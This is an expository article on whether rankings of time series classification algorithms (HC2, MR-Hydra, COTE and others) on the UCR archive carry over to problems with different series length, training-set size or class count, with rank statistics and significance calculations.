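# Whether benchmark rankings of learning algorithms hold for problems with different length, sample size or class count

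## How a benchmark ranking is made and what it claims

A benchmark ranking orders learning algorithms by how well they perform across a fixed set of datasets. Researchers publish such rankings to show that a new method improves on older ones. Practitioners use them to choose a method to try on their own problem, which nobody has benchmarked. This works only if the order carries over to that problem, which may have longer inputs, fewer training examples or more classes than most of the datasets behind the ranking. Since 2017, researchers who compare time series classifiers have examined how far their rankings carry over by breaking them down by these properties.

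A learning algorithm takes labelled examples and returns a model that predicts labels for new examples. In time series classification, each example is a series, an ordered sequence of measurements such as a heartbeat trace, and its label comes from a fixed list of classes. Researchers split a dataset of labelled examples into a training set, from which the algorithm learns, and a test set. The algorithm's accuracy is the share of test examples that the resulting model labels correctly. A benchmark collection is a fixed set of datasets on which anyone can run an algorithm and compare the results with other people's.

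The standard collection for time series is the UCR archive, which began at the University of California, Riverside, in 2002 with 16 datasets and grew to 85 in 2015 and 128 in 2018. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018) reports that before the archive existed, the vast majority of papers tested on a single artificial dataset that their own authors had created, so nobody could tell whether the field was making progress. The archive's datasets vary widely in their measurable properties, or data characteristics. According to the list in *TimePoint* (2025), a paper on aligning time series, Coffee has 28 training series of 286 points each, in 2 classes, while ElectricDevices has 8,926 training series of 96 points, in 7 classes. CinCECGTorso has only 40 training series, of 1,639 points each, and Adiac has 37 classes.

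Every dataset in the archive has one fixed split into training and test data, so another team running the same deterministic method should get exactly the same accuracy. Dau and colleagues defend the fixed split for this reason, but they also give a good reason not to rely on it. A researcher running a deterministic algorithm once wrote to them about accuracies that differed from theirs by as much as 6% on some datasets, because one copy of the data was rounded to six decimal places and the other to eight. On a small test set, classifying a single series differently can noticeably change the accuracy. They propose pooling the training and test data, drawing many new splits with the same sizes and class proportions, and averaging the results. *Bake off redux* (Middlehurst, Schäfer and Bagnall, 2023), a large comparison of time series classifiers published in a journal in 2024, did this 30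 times per dataset. Resampling makes the accuracy on each dataset more stable, but the statistics of a ranking are limited by the number of datasets, which resampling does not increase.

### From accuracies to ranks

The obvious summary is to average each algorithm's accuracy over all datasets. Demšar (2006) argued against it in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, the paper that shaped how the field presents its results. An accuracy of 90% may be poor on one problem and excellent on another, so the numbers do not share a scale, and a single total failure can outweigh decent results everywhere else. Ranks avoid both troubles. Let $r_d(m)$ be the rank of algorithm $m$ on dataset $d$: 1 for the most accurate algorithm, 2 for the next, with tied algorithms sharing the mean of the places they occupy. The average rank over $N$ datasets is

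$$R(m) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{d} r_d(m),$$

and lower is better. A small invented example has three algorithms and four datasets, with ranks in parentheses after the accuracies.

| Dataset | Training examples | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0.90 (1) | 0.85 (2) | 0.80 (3) |
| 2 | 90 | 0.78 (1) | 0.70 (3) | 0.74 (2) |
| 3 | 800 | 0.88 (2) | 0.91 (1) | 0.84 (3) |
| 4 | 2,000 | 0.93 (2) | 0.95 (1) | 0.91 (3) |
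| Average rank, all four | | 1.50 | 1.75 | 2.75 |
| Average rank, datasets 1 and 2 | | 1.00 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Average rank, datasets 3 and 4 | | 2.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

A leads overall, but B wins on both datasets with large training sets. Datasets that share a range of one characteristic form a subgroup, and a stratified analysis computes the ranking separately within each subgroup. The overall average rank is the mean of the subgroup averages, weighted by each subgroup's share of the collection. If datasets with small training sets made up a share $w$ of the collection and the subgroup averages stayed the same, A's average rank would be $2 - w$ and B's would be $1 + 1.5w$, so A would lead only when $w$ is above 0.4. A collector with better access to large datasets could therefore have published the opposite ranking for the same two algorithms.

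The ranking of real classifiers can change with training-set size. *Should we Reload Time Series Classification Performance Evaluation?* (2019) recomputed the average ranks of 11 methods on datasets selected by training-set size. WEASEL and the shapelet transform ranked best on datasets with more than 500 training examples. The ensemble CoTE gained the advantage when datasets with smaller training sets were included.

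Gaps between average ranks can also arise by luck, especially with few datasets. The Friedman test compares the observed averages with what would happen if, on every dataset, all orderings of the $k$ algorithms were equally likely. Each algorithm would then average about $(k+1)/2$. The statistic

$$\chi^2_F = \frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\left[\sum_m R(m)^2 - \frac{k(k+1)^2}{4}\right]$$

grows as the averages spread out. For the table above it comes to 3.5, and with three algorithms it would have to reach roughly 6 to count as significant at the usual 5% level.

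A significant Friedman result shows only that some of the algorithms differ. To find out which, Demšar recommended the Nemenyi test, under which two algorithms differ significantly if their average ranks are at least one critical difference apart:

$$CD = q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}.$$

The factor $q$ depends on the number of algorithms. At the 5% level it is 2.343 for three algorithms and 3.031 for eight. In the invented table the critical difference is 1.66, which is larger than even the gap of 1.25 between A and C. For eight algorithms on 112 datasets the critical difference is 0.99, or about one rank. The Friedman and Nemenyi tests can disagree. In Demšar's example, which compares four variants of the decision-tree learner C4.5 on 14 datasets, the Friedman test rejected equality, but the Nemenyi test could not identify which variants differed, because the critical difference of 1.25 was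 larger than the gap of 1.18 between the best and the worst.

The first large comparison of time series classifiers, in 2017, used the Nemenyi test for its diagram. According to the *Benchmarking* page in the documentation of aeon, a software toolkit that archives these results, the researchers behind the comparison then switched to pairwise Wilcoxon signed-rank tests. A Wilcoxon test takes the difference in accuracy between two algorithms on each dataset, ranks these differences by size, and compares the sum of the ranks for one algorithm's wins with the sum for its losses. Testing many pairs raises the chance of a false positive, so the researchers add the Holm correction, which tightens the threshold according to the number of tests.

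Leaderboards for tabular data often report Elo ratings, a system from chess. A fitting procedure gives each algorithm $m$ a rating $E_m$ so that its predicted chance of beating algorithm $j$ is $1/(1+10^{(E_j-E_m)/400})$. By the conversion in *TILE* (2026), a lead of 100 points means a predicted 64% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 points means 91%. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, so a leaderboard has to fix one rating as a reference. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 51 tables, sets a default random forest at 1,000.

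### How the other algorithms change the order

An average rank looks like a property of one algorithm. It is really a sum over that algorithm's rivals:

$$R(m) = 1 + \sum_{j \neq m} (\text{share of datasets on which } j \text{ beats } m),$$

with a tie counting as half. Change the rivals and the sum changes, possibly by different amounts for different algorithms. In the invented table A and B beat each other twice, so without C they would tie at 1.50. A's lead comes entirely from dataset 2, where C finished between them.

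*Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2015) gives an extreme example of how the other algorithms in a comparison can change the result for A and B. On 20 constructed datasets, A and B each win ten times, by identical margins, so any sensible test of A against B alone returns a p value of 1. The example then adds three more algorithms. Where B is ahead, all three finish between A and B. Where A is ahead, one finishes below both and the other two finish above both. The average ranks of A and B then differ by 1.5, which exceeds the critical difference of 1.4, so the difference is significant under the mean-ranks test.

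This example is artificial, but the mechanism is common. A paper that introduces a new method usually includes a few weaker variants of it. The new method ranks just one place behind an older rival on datasets where the rival wins, but the rival falls below the variants too on datasets where the new method wins, which worsens the rival's average rank. Benavoli and colleagues also compared naive Bayes with a refinement called hidden naive Bayes, using the accuracies of seven standard classifiers on 54 datasets. When they ranked the pair with two of the other five classifiers, the difference was significant for seven of the ten possible choices of those two. A Wilcoxon test on the pair gives a p-value of 0.0002 regardless of which other classifiers are included.

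The same happens in time series rankings. In *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation*, Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023) ranked DrCIF, a forest built on intervals of the series, against InceptionTime, an ensemble of neural networks, on 108 UCR datasets. InceptionTime had the better average rank when the comparison also included ResNet, a weaker neural network. When they replaced ResNet with STSF, a weaker interval method, DrCIF had the better average rank, and the difference was now significant, although neither method's accuracy had changed on any dataset.

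WEASEL 2.0 classifies series by counting short symbolic words, and QUANT uses quantiles of intervals. Middlehurst and colleagues point out that, in their own results, WEASEL 2.0 beat QUANT on 57 of 112 datasets and lost on 51, but had a worse average rank than QUANT in a comparison of eight classifiers. The published counts of wins, ties and losses give average ranks of 4.65 for WEASEL 2.0 and 4.63 for QUANT. QUANT beat FreshPRINCE, a feature-based method, on 80 datasets, while WEASEL 2.0 beat it on only 69. Without FreshPRINCE, the average ranks become 4.28 for WEASEL 2.0 and 4.36 for QUANT, which puts WEASEL 2.0 ahead.

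Not every position in such a ranking is arbitrary. Close pairs such as WEASEL 2.0 and QUANT (Wilcoxon p = 0.28) swap places easily, but the order of the top two methods is more stable. These are HIVE-COTE 2 (HC2), a large ensemble, and MultiRocket-Hydra (MR-Hydra), a fast method based on convolutions. HC2 beat MR-Hydra on 59 datasets and lost on 46, and each of the six other methods beat HC2 on fewer datasets than it beat MR-Hydra. Removing any of those six therefore cannot reverse the order of the top two. Readers can easily check this if a paper includes the pairwise counts.

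Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues propose reporting those counts as the main result instead of the ranking. For every pair of algorithms, their multiple comparison matrix gives the mean difference in accuracy, the wins, ties and losses, and a Wilcoxon p value. It orders the algorithms by mean accuracy, so a third algorithm cannot change the relative order of two others. However, Demšar objected to this kind of average, and very low accuracy on one dataset will lower a method's mean. Ranks have the opposite fault, since they count a loss by a tiny margin the same as a loss by 20 points.

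Benavoli and colleagues consider the Holm correction or something like it necessary. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues drop it because the threshold for one pair depends on the p values of all the other pairs, so the choice of other algorithms can again affect the result. They took four classifiers, including HC2 and DrCIF, and added every possible set of four others from a pool of 19. The 3,876 sets produced four different patterns of significance among the original four classifiers, and no pattern appeared in as many as half of the sets. But without a correction, one or two of the 28 pairs formed by eight equally good algorithms will look significant at the 5% level by chance. Uncorrected p values are therefore fine for describing one pair that a reader cared about beforehand, but a poor way to search a table for winners.

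The same limits apply to Elo. When every algorithm has a result on every dataset and both summaries use the same results, sorting by Elo gives the same order as sorting by average rank, because both orders depend only on each algorithm's total wins. An algorithm's Elo rating also depends on which other algorithms are included. *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the ratings of its 68 reference entries can change whenever a new candidate joins the fit, so it calculates every rating difference within a single fit. *Thinking in Depth* (2026) warns that Elo values from different benchmarks are not on a common scale.

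### What a reader may conclude from a ranking

An average rank accurately describes how an algorithm performed relative to $k-1$ others on $N$ datasets. A reader with a new problem needs the ranking to hold beyond those datasets, and how far beyond depends on the problem.

If the problem resembles those in the collection, the reader needs the ranking to hold for new datasets of the same kind. Formally, the collection is a sample from some distribution of datasets, and $R(m)$ estimates the expected rank of $m$ on the next draw. Gusev and Zaytsev (2026), in *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, mention this formulation but leave it out of scope. They aim instead to reproduce the full collection's ranking with much less computing, and five well-chosen datasets give a rank correlation of 0.95 with the ranking on all 112. This result is not evidence that the ranking holds for a new dataset.

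The UCR archive is not a random sample of any population of problems. Dau and colleagues acknowledge that it leans towards Keogh's own interests, such as insects and astronomy, towards data that were easy to produce with a scanner or camera, and towards data without privacy problems. Developers have also tuned their methods on it for years. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues therefore treat a benchmark p value as a measure of how far apart two sets of results are, not as a forecast for unseen data.

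This reading therefore has to be tested on new datasets, gathered in roughly the same way as the old ones, that nobody used while designing the methods. Middlehurst and colleagues assembled 30 datasets for this purpose, but only eleven were entirely new to the archive. Fifteen were already in it in a form with unequal lengths or missing values, which the team padded out or removed, and four are regression problems with the target divided into classes.

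A reader with several thousand training series might sensibly ignore the overall ranking and look only at datasets with large training sets. Conclusions about that subgroup need evidence from within it, which is often thin. Of the 142 datasets that Middlehurst and colleagues used in all, 21 have 700 or more training examples. Algorithm A may also lead in one subgroup and algorithm B in another just by chance, because two noisy rankings will often disagree. Evidence that the ranking depends on a characteristic such as training set size must show that the difference between A and B changes with that characteristic, which statisticians call an interaction, and that no other characteristic that varies with it explains the change.

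Researchers also have to fix the boundaries of a subgroup before they look at the results. Dau and colleagues demonstrate the risk with a deliberately poor method that discards the first quarter of every series and measures plain Euclidean distance on the rest. It beat Euclidean distance on the whole series on all 20 datasets that they picked for the purpose, but across all 85 datasets it won 19 times and lost or drew 66 times. Defining a subgroup by series length is easier to justify, but a researcher who tries several cut-offs and reports the most striking one is also choosing datasets by their results.

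The most demanding claim concerns problems outside the collection's range, where no dataset in the collection can test it directly. Erickson and colleagues state the limits of their collection. They selected 51 datasets from 1,053 and excluded tables with fewer than 500 or more than 250,000 training rows, as well as data with time dependence or a shift between training and use. The UCR archive also has limits, though nobody chose them. Its largest training set has just under 9,000 series. When the maintainers asked colleagues in 2018 what they missed most, François Petitjean of Monash University answered that the community should probably be moving towards millions of examples. *The Multiverse of Time Series Machine Learning* (2026) describes a newer repository, MONSTER, intended for much larger time series problems.

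Results from such a collection are the direct evidence. Without one, a reader can extrapolate from the collection available, but this requires a trend measured across the range it covers and a reason to expect the trend to continue. The reason matters more, because a curve fitted to training sets of 50 to 5,000 examples is weak evidence on its own about training sets of a million. A problem can also be out of range when each of its properties is within range separately. The UCR archive has datasets with 8,000 training series and datasets with series of 1,600 points, but none with both.

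## What the time series comparisons found by length, sample size and class count

Most of the evidence on how time series rankings change with the data comes from two large comparisons, which their organisers called bake-offs. In *The great time series classification bake off*, Bagnall, Lines and colleagues (2017) rewrote 18 recent algorithms in one Java framework and ran them on the 85 datasets then in the UCR archive. Middlehurst and colleagues repeated the exercise some years later with newer algorithms and 142 datasets. Both teams broke their rankings down by data characteristics in much the same way. The two final line-ups have no algorithm in common, so we can check whether patterns from the first study recur in the second with different methods.

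### The 2017 comparison

Bagnall and colleagues drew 100 random splits of each of 85 datasets and trained every classifier on all 8,500 splits. For algorithms with settings to tune, they tried up to 100 values and chose among them using only the training data. The series had 24 to 2,709 points, the training sets had 16 to 8,926 examples, and the number of classes ranged from 2 to 60. Twenty of the datasets had 50 or fewer training examples.

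The team compared the 18 algorithms with two benchmarks. One was dynamic time warping, which stretches two series to align them before measuring the distance between them, and gives a new series the label of its nearest training example. The other was rotation forest, a general-purpose ensemble of decision trees. Only nine of the 18 were significantly more accurate than both. COTE was the most accurate by a wide margin, averaging about 8 percentage points above either benchmark. It combines the votes of 35 classifiers, some of which use the raw series while others use its frequencies, its correlation with itself over time, or short patterns that help identify its class. Some members of the team had designed COTE, and they called the findings "a little embarrassing".

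They then sorted the datasets into six groups by class count and into four by training-set size, and averaged each algorithm's rank within every group. The table shows six of the nine algorithms. ST, the shapelet transform, looks for short patterns that indicate a class, while BOSS counts how often patterns recur. EE is an ensemble of nearest-neighbour classifiers that tolerate shifts in time, and MSM is a single classifier of that type. TSF is a forest that uses intervals of the series. Some ranks are above nine because the ranking included other algorithms; the study evaluated 37 classifiers.

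| Subgroup | Datasets | COTE | ST | BOSS | EE | TSF | MSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 classes | 31 | 3.16 | 4.55 | 4.26 | 8.97 | 9.53 | 11.94 |
| 3 classes | 12 | 2.92 | 4.00 | 3.67 | 7.67 | 8.83 | 12.92 |
| 4–5 classes | 11 | 3.91 | 7.05 | 6.41 | 7.45 | 7.00 | 10.82 |
| 6–7 classes | 11 | 2.05 | 6.05 | 7.36 | 5.77 | 10.45 | 10.91 |
| 8–12 classes | 10 | 1.50 | 6.00 | 11.70 | 4.00 | 9.10 | 8.70 |
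| 13 or more classes | 10 | 1.81 | 6.63 | 7.06 | 4.00 | 11.31 | 6.00 |
| Under 100 training examples | 28 | 3.39 | 6.04 | 5.64 | 7.79 | 11.13 | 10.89 |
| 100–399 | 28 | 2.09 | 5.75 | 5.66 | 5.98 | 10.36 | 8.96 |
| 400–799 | 15 | 2.53 | 4.33 | 5.60 | 7.53 | 6.93 | 12.40 |
| 800 or more | 14 | 2.86 | 4.29 | 7.93 | 7.00 | 6.21 | 12.00 |

COTE has the best average rank in all ten groups. Its smallest lead is 0.75 of a place, over BOSS on three-class problems. The order of the other eight algorithms varies between groups. BOSS is second in the three groups with the fewest classes, and EE is second in the three with the most. MSM rises from last on two-class problems to third on problems with 13 or more classes. As training sets grow, TSF rises from eighth to fourth and BOSS falls from second to eighth, so BOSS's rank on small datasets is a poor guide for a problem with a thousand training series.

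Bagnall and colleagues report that the ranks differed significantly between the class-count groups, but some of the averages are based on few datasets. COTE's worst average rank, 3.91, is for the eleven datasets with four or five classes. One of these is FaceFour, which has 24 training examples and on which COTE came 22nd of the 37 classifiers. If the table covers the same 37, leaving out FaceFour improves the 3.91 to 2.10. It also improves COTE's average on the smallest training sets from 3.39 to 2.70, slightly better than its 2.86 on the largest, so its apparent weakness on small training sets would come from that one dataset.

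BOSS's average worsens from 4.26 on two-class problems to 7.06 on those with 13 or more classes, but it is worst in between, at 11.70 for 8 to 12 classes. Four of the ten datasets in that middle group come from a single library of hand gestures. Three of the four hold the x, y and z axes of the same movements, and BOSS was the least accurate of the nine algorithms on each of those three. All four have 896 training series, which also places them among the 14 datasets in the largest training-set group, where BOSS did badly too. BOSS may have trouble with many classes, with large training sets or just with these gestures. Bagnall and colleagues examined each characteristic on its own because they did not have enough datasets "to usefully assess interactions", meaning the joint effects of two characteristics.

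The study's tuning procedure may explain part of BOSS's 7.93. On the eight largest datasets, all in the group with 800 or more training examples, the team tuned the slowest and most memory-intensive algorithms on only a sample of the training data. Both BOSS and ST were tuned this way, although ST still improved.

The published ranks in the row for 13 or more classes fit an average over eight datasets, not ten. Ranks come in whole or half steps, so an average over ten datasets must be a multiple of 0.05, and 1.81 is not. The ranks for the other two datasets can be roughly recovered from the training-set groups. Including them leaves COTE at about 1.8 and moves BOSS to about 6.7, so the conclusion doesn't change.

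The team published no comparable table of ranks for series length, which they considered the least informative of the three characteristics. They noticed only that rotation forest did relatively worse on longer series, while BOSS and similar methods did slightly better.

### The 2024 comparison

Middlehurst and colleagues first sorted the algorithms into eight categories by the kind of information each extracts from a series, and compared the members of each category on 112 UCR datasets. They then compared the best algorithm from each category on those 112 datasets and 30 more, with 30 random splits of each dataset. Five of these eight algorithms were HC2, MR-Hydra, QUANT, WEASEL 2.0 and FreshPRINCE. The other three were RDST, which uses randomly sampled shapelets; H-InceptionTime, a version of the InceptionTime neural network with some hand-designed filters; and Proximity Forest, whose trees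 split the data by distance to example series.

Because of the knockout, the subgroup tables show only how the ranking varies among the eight algorithms that came first in their categories overall. An algorithm that came second in its category overall was left out, even if it would have come first on large training sets. The best available method for a given subgroup may therefore be missing from the tables.

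The next table gives the average ranks of the six strongest finalists. The first row is the weighted mean of the subgroup averages.

| Subgroup | Datasets | HC2 | MR-Hydra | RDST | H-InceptionTime | QUANT | WEASEL 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 142 | 3.06 | 3.30 | 4.35 | 4.49 | 4.54 | 4.78 |
| Length 1–199 | 44 | 3.28 | 3.43 | 4.72 | 4.86 | 4.15 | 4.59 |
| Length 200–499 | 44 | 3.08 | 2.89 | 3.66 | 4.72 | 4.94 | 4.51 |
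| Length 500–999 | 27 | 3.09 | 3.48 | 5.02 | 3.19 | 4.85 | 4.98 |
| Length 1,000 or more | 27 | 2.63 | 3.56 | 4.22 | 4.80 | 4.20 | 5.33 |
| 1–99 training examples | 42 | 2.70 | 3.68 | 4.33 | 5.20 | 4.58 | 4.35 |
| 100–299 | 32 | 2.81 | 3.39 | 3.45 | 4.20 | 4.80 | 4.81 |
| 300–699 | 47 | 3.26 | 3.17 | 4.79 | 4.32 | 4.50 | 4.86 |
| 700 or more | 21 | 3.71 | 2.67 | 4.79 | 3.86 | 4.14 | 5.43 |
| 2 classes | 50 | 3.38 | 3.20 | 4.81 | 4.57 | 4.11 | 4.75 |
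| 3–5 classes | 38 | 2.79 | 3.62 | 4.34 | 4.78 | 4.59 | 4.79 |
| 6–10 classes | 30 | 2.85 | 3.68 | 4.08 | 4.97 | 4.52 | 4.85 |
| 11 or more classes | 24 | 3.08 | 2.50 | 3.75 | 3.25 | 5.38 | 4.75 |

The rankings change most regularly with training-set size. With fewer than 100 training examples, HC2 is ahead of MR-Hydra by 0.98 of a place. It leads by 0.58 in the next group and trails by 0.09 in the third. With 700 or more examples, MR-Hydra is ahead by 1.04. H-InceptionTime rises from sixth on the smallest training sets to third on the largest, where it is only 0.15 behind HC2. FreshPRINCE, usually seventh, reaches fifth on the largest training sets, and WEASEL 2.0 falls from fourth to seventh.

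The rankings show no such regular pattern across class counts. MR-Hydra leads on two-class problems, trails HC2 by 0.83 in both middle groups, and leads again by 0.58 with 11 classes or more, so the first three groups did not predict the leader in the fourth. H-InceptionTime falls from fourth to sixth over the first three groups, then rises to third in the last. Only QUANT moves fairly steadily, from third place with two classes to sixth with 11 or more.

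The results by series length are similarly mixed. HC2 has its best average, 2.63, on series of at least 1,000 points, where it leads MR-Hydra by 0.93. Middlehurst and colleagues conclude that HC2 does better on longer series, but MR-Hydra is ahead at 200 to 499 points, so the lead changes twice as series get longer.

Middlehurst and colleagues also write that HC2 and MR-Hydra are first or second in every category. This holds in 11 of the 12 subgroups in their tables. The exception is series of 500 to 999 points, where H-InceptionTime is second with 3.19 and MR-Hydra is third with 3.48.

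The correction page that Middlehurst and colleagues keep for the study concerns four of the 30 additional datasets, the former regression problems. The team fixed these datasets after the first preprint, but some old values remained in the published list of datasets and the table of individual accuracies. The page does not mention the subgroup tables. Even if those tables include old results, the reversal between the smallest and largest training sets would stand, because the four datasets have between 140 and 471 training examples and belong to neither group. The order of the leaders at 300 to 699 examples is less secure, because three of the four datasets are in that group and MR-Hydra's lead of 0.09 in average rank amounts to about four rank places in total over 47 datasets.

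### Which positions held

In both studies the strongest methods overall stayed near the top in almost every subgroup. Whether the winner changed depended largely on the size of its overall lead. In 2017 COTE's average rank over all 85 datasets was more than two and a half places better than that of ST, the next best, and no subgroup reversed that lead. In 2024 HC2's overall lead over MR-Hydra was only 0.24 of a place, and the gap between them shifted by about two places from the smallest training sets to the largest, which is enough to reverse their order but not to overturn a lead as large as COTE's. Four algorithms in the middle of the 2024 table are also close, within 0.43 of a place overall, so third place goes to QUANT in some subgroups and to RDST or H-InceptionTime in others.

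For someone choosing between the top two, the reversal matters less than it may seem from the ranks. On the 112 UCR datasets, HC2 averaged 89.1% accuracy and MR-Hydra 88.4%, although the difference on any one problem can be larger. Their training times differ much more. HC2 took 264 hours to train on all 142 datasets, including 66 hours on one of them, while MR-Hydra took 1.3 hours. On large training sets, MR-Hydra is therefore both more accurate and faster to train. Middlehurst and colleagues recommend HC2 for small training sets and for users who need to know how probable each label is, since MR-Hydra returns only the label.

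The next table pairs algorithms of the same type from the 2017 and 2024 studies and gives each one's average rank in the lowest and highest groups. Only the directions of the changes can be compared between the studies, not their sizes, because one study ranked up to 37 classifiers and the other ranked eight.

| Type | Algorithms | Smallest to largest training sets, 2017 | Same, 2024 | Fewest to most classes, 2017 | Same, 2024 |
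|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | MSM, Proximity Forest | 10.89 to 12.00 | 5.68 to 6.79 | 11.94 to 6.00 | 6.23 to 6.71 |
| Pattern counts | BOSS, WEASEL 2.0 | 5.64 to 7.93 | 4.35 to 5.43 | 4.26 to 7.06 | 4.75 to 4.75 |
| Intervals | TSF, QUANT | 11.13 to 6.21 | 4.58 to 4.14 | 9.53 to 11.31 | 4.11 to 5.38 |
| Shapelets | ST, RDST | 6.04 to 4.29 | 4.33 to 4.79 | 4.55 to 6.63 | 4.81 to 3.75 |

With larger training sets, every type of method except the shapelet methods changed rank in the same direction in both comparisons. Methods that compare distances or count patterns ranked worse, and interval methods ranked better, though QUANT gained less than half a place. With more classes, only the interval methods changed rank in the same direction both times. MSM ranked much better while Proximity Forest ranked slightly worse, and the two shapelet methods moved in opposite directions. This suggests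 that the 2017 study's findings on class count reflect particular algorithms, or a few datasets, more than whole types of method. The agreement on training-set size is better evidence, but the two comparisons are not independent, because the later collection grew out of the earlier one and shares many of its datasets.

### Evidence from 2026

In *SEA-Net*, Rehman and Mondal (2026) report a stable ranking between their own neural network, which is small enough for a microcontroller, and MILLET, which is about ten times larger and uses InceptionTime as its main component. With the same training budget, SEA-Net averaged 81.0% accuracy on the 85 older UCR datasets and MILLET averaged 82.7%. When they grouped the datasets by series length and by training-set size, they found that SEA-Net did not fall further behind on long series or small training sets. They also found that the gap did not grow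 with class imbalance, which is how unevenly the examples are spread over the classes. They did not group the datasets by class count.

This is limited evidence of stability, because three of the ranking's four entries were MILLET: once with its published results, once retrained by its original recipe and once retrained by the new one. The check therefore compares only two convolutional networks, SEA-Net and MILLET, whose order is less likely to change than that of, say, HC2 and MR-Hydra. Even their order may not be entirely stable. Rehman and Mondal list accuracies for each dataset, and 14 of the datasets have 800 or more training series. SEA-Net beats the MILLET trained on the same budget on seven of these, ties on three and loses on four, although MILLET has the higher average over the whole archive. Against MILLET's published results, SEA-Net wins on only three of the 14.

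RocketPFN (O'Rourke, Trisovic and Bertsimas, 2026), a newer method than HC2, uses thousands of random filters to turn each series into a row of numbers. It then passes the rows to TabPFN, a tabular foundation model, which is a network pretrained on a very large number of artificial tables. TabPFN can label new rows using the training rows as input, without retraining. On 92 UCR datasets, with 30 splits of each, RocketPFN and HC2 both averaged 90.0% accuracy, with no significant difference between them (Wilcoxon test, p = 0.50). RocketPFN was significantly more accurate than each of the four classifiers that make up HC2. It took a median of 30 seconds per split on a graphics processor.

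The version of TabPFN in this comparison handles at most ten classes, so O'Rourke and colleagues had to leave out 25 of the 128 datasets in the archive. Their result therefore does not cover problems with 11 or more classes, one of the subgroups where HC2 lost to MR-Hydra in 2024. Leaving these problems out also favours HC2 over MR-Hydra. Without the 24 datasets in that subgroup, HC2's overall lead in the 2024 study would grow from 0.24 of a place to 0.40. A later version of TabPFN accepts more classes and would allow a fuller comparison.

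Both bake-offs used only series with a single measurement at each time point. Many practical problems are multivariate, with several measurements at each point, such as the channels of a brain recording. Until recently the standard multivariate archive had 30 datasets, too few to divide into useful subgroups. *The Multiverse of Time Series Machine Learning* expands it to 133 problems and reports a first benchmark of established classifiers, including the finalists of the 2024 study that can handle multivariate data. The benchmark uses only the single split supplied with each dataset, and its organisers describe it as "a starting point rather than a comprehensive bake off". They also warn that brain recordings and human activity data are over-represented. But several of the new datasets have millions of examples, and some have series tens of thousands of points long. A breakdown by training-set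 size on this archive could show whether MR-Hydra's advantage over HC2 continues beyond 8,926 examples, the largest training set in either bake-off.

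## How little a small subgroup can show

MR-Hydra overtakes HC2 on large training sets in the 2024 comparison, but only 21 datasets have training sets that large. Even if two algorithms are equally good, one will almost always lead over 21 datasets, and it may not be the one that leads elsewhere. A change of leader is evidence of a real difference only if the gap between the algorithms is larger than chance alone would be likely to produce.

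### The error in an average rank

Suppose all $k$ algorithms in a comparison are equally good, so that every finishing order is equally likely on every dataset. The rank of one algorithm then has a variance of $(k^2-1)/12$, which is 5.25 for eight algorithms. Two ranks on the same dataset also tend to move apart, since only one algorithm can come first, and this raises the variance of their difference from 10.5 to $k(k+1)/6 = 12$. The standard deviation is therefore about 3.5 places on a single dataset. Over $N$ independent datasets, the difference between two average ranks has a standard error of

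$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}.$$

The gap between two equally good algorithms exceeds 1.96 standard errors by chance about one time in twenty. For eight algorithms, the critical difference of the Nemenyi test is 3.031 standard errors, because the test limits the chance of any false positive across all 28 pairs.

| Datasets | Standard error | Critical difference |
|---|---|---|
| 142 (whole collection) | 0.29 | 0.88 |
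| 42 (under 100 training examples) | 0.53 | 1.62 |
| 21 (700 or more) | 0.76 | 2.29 |
| 7 (about what one small application domain contributes) | 1.31 | 3.97 |

Over all 142 datasets, 18 of the 28 pairs of algorithms differ in average rank by more than the critical difference, and one more pair is borderline. Over the 21 datasets with large training sets, only five pairs differ significantly. With seven datasets, an algorithm that averages third place is not significantly better than one that averages between sixth and seventh. Halving the error in the average ranks requires four times as many datasets.

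### Testing the reversal between HC2 and MR-Hydra

The Nemenyi threshold is stricter than necessary for a single pair of algorithms chosen before seeing the results, where a difference of 1.96 standard errors is enough. MR-Hydra's lead of 1.04 places on the largest training sets is not significant even by this standard. It is about 1.4 standard errors, and equally good algorithms would differ by at least that much about 17% of the time. HC2's lead of 0.98 places on the smallest training sets is not significant either. It is about 1.8 standard errors, and equally good algorithms would differ by at least that much about 7% of the time.

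Training-set size may still make a difference. The claim at issue is that the gap changes with training-set size, and the two gaps point in opposite directions, so the change is 0.98 + 1.04 = 2.02 places. The two groups have no dataset in common, so their variances add to 12/42 + 12/21 = 0.86, which gives a standard error of 0.93. The change is about 2.2 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one at least as large about 3% of the time.

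The opposite mistake, which is more common, is to conclude that an algorithm is better only on one kind of data because its lead is significant in one subgroup and not in another. Suppose algorithm A leads B by 0.9 places both in a subgroup of 84 datasets and in one of 21. The lead is 2.4 standard errors in the large subgroup and 1.2 in the small one, so it is significant only in the large one, even though its size is the same in both. Finding out whether an advantage depends on a characteristic requires testing the difference between the two leads.

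Two subgroups can show effects in opposite directions without differing significantly. *The prevention of progression of arterial disease and diabetes (POPADAD) trial* tested aspirin in people with diabetes and compared subgroups by the ratio of ankle to arm blood pressure. On aspirin, patients with lower ratios had fewer heart attacks, strokes and similar events (a hazard ratio of 0.81, where 1 means no effect), while patients with higher ratios had more (1.28). A direct test of the difference between the subgroups gave p = 0.089, which the investigators reported as not significant.

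The same calculation for all three characteristics in the 2024 comparison gives the following table. A negative lead means that MR-Hydra is ahead.

| Characteristic | HC2's lead, lowest group | HC2's lead, highest group | Change | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-set size | 0.98 | −1.04 | −2.02 | 0.93 | 2.2 |
| Series length | 0.15 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.9 |
| Class count | −0.18 | −0.58 | −0.40 | 0.86 | 0.5 |

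The published remark that HC2 does better on longer series has little support. Its lead of 0.93 on the longest series is 1.4 standard errors, and that lead differs from its lead on the shortest series by less than one standard error.

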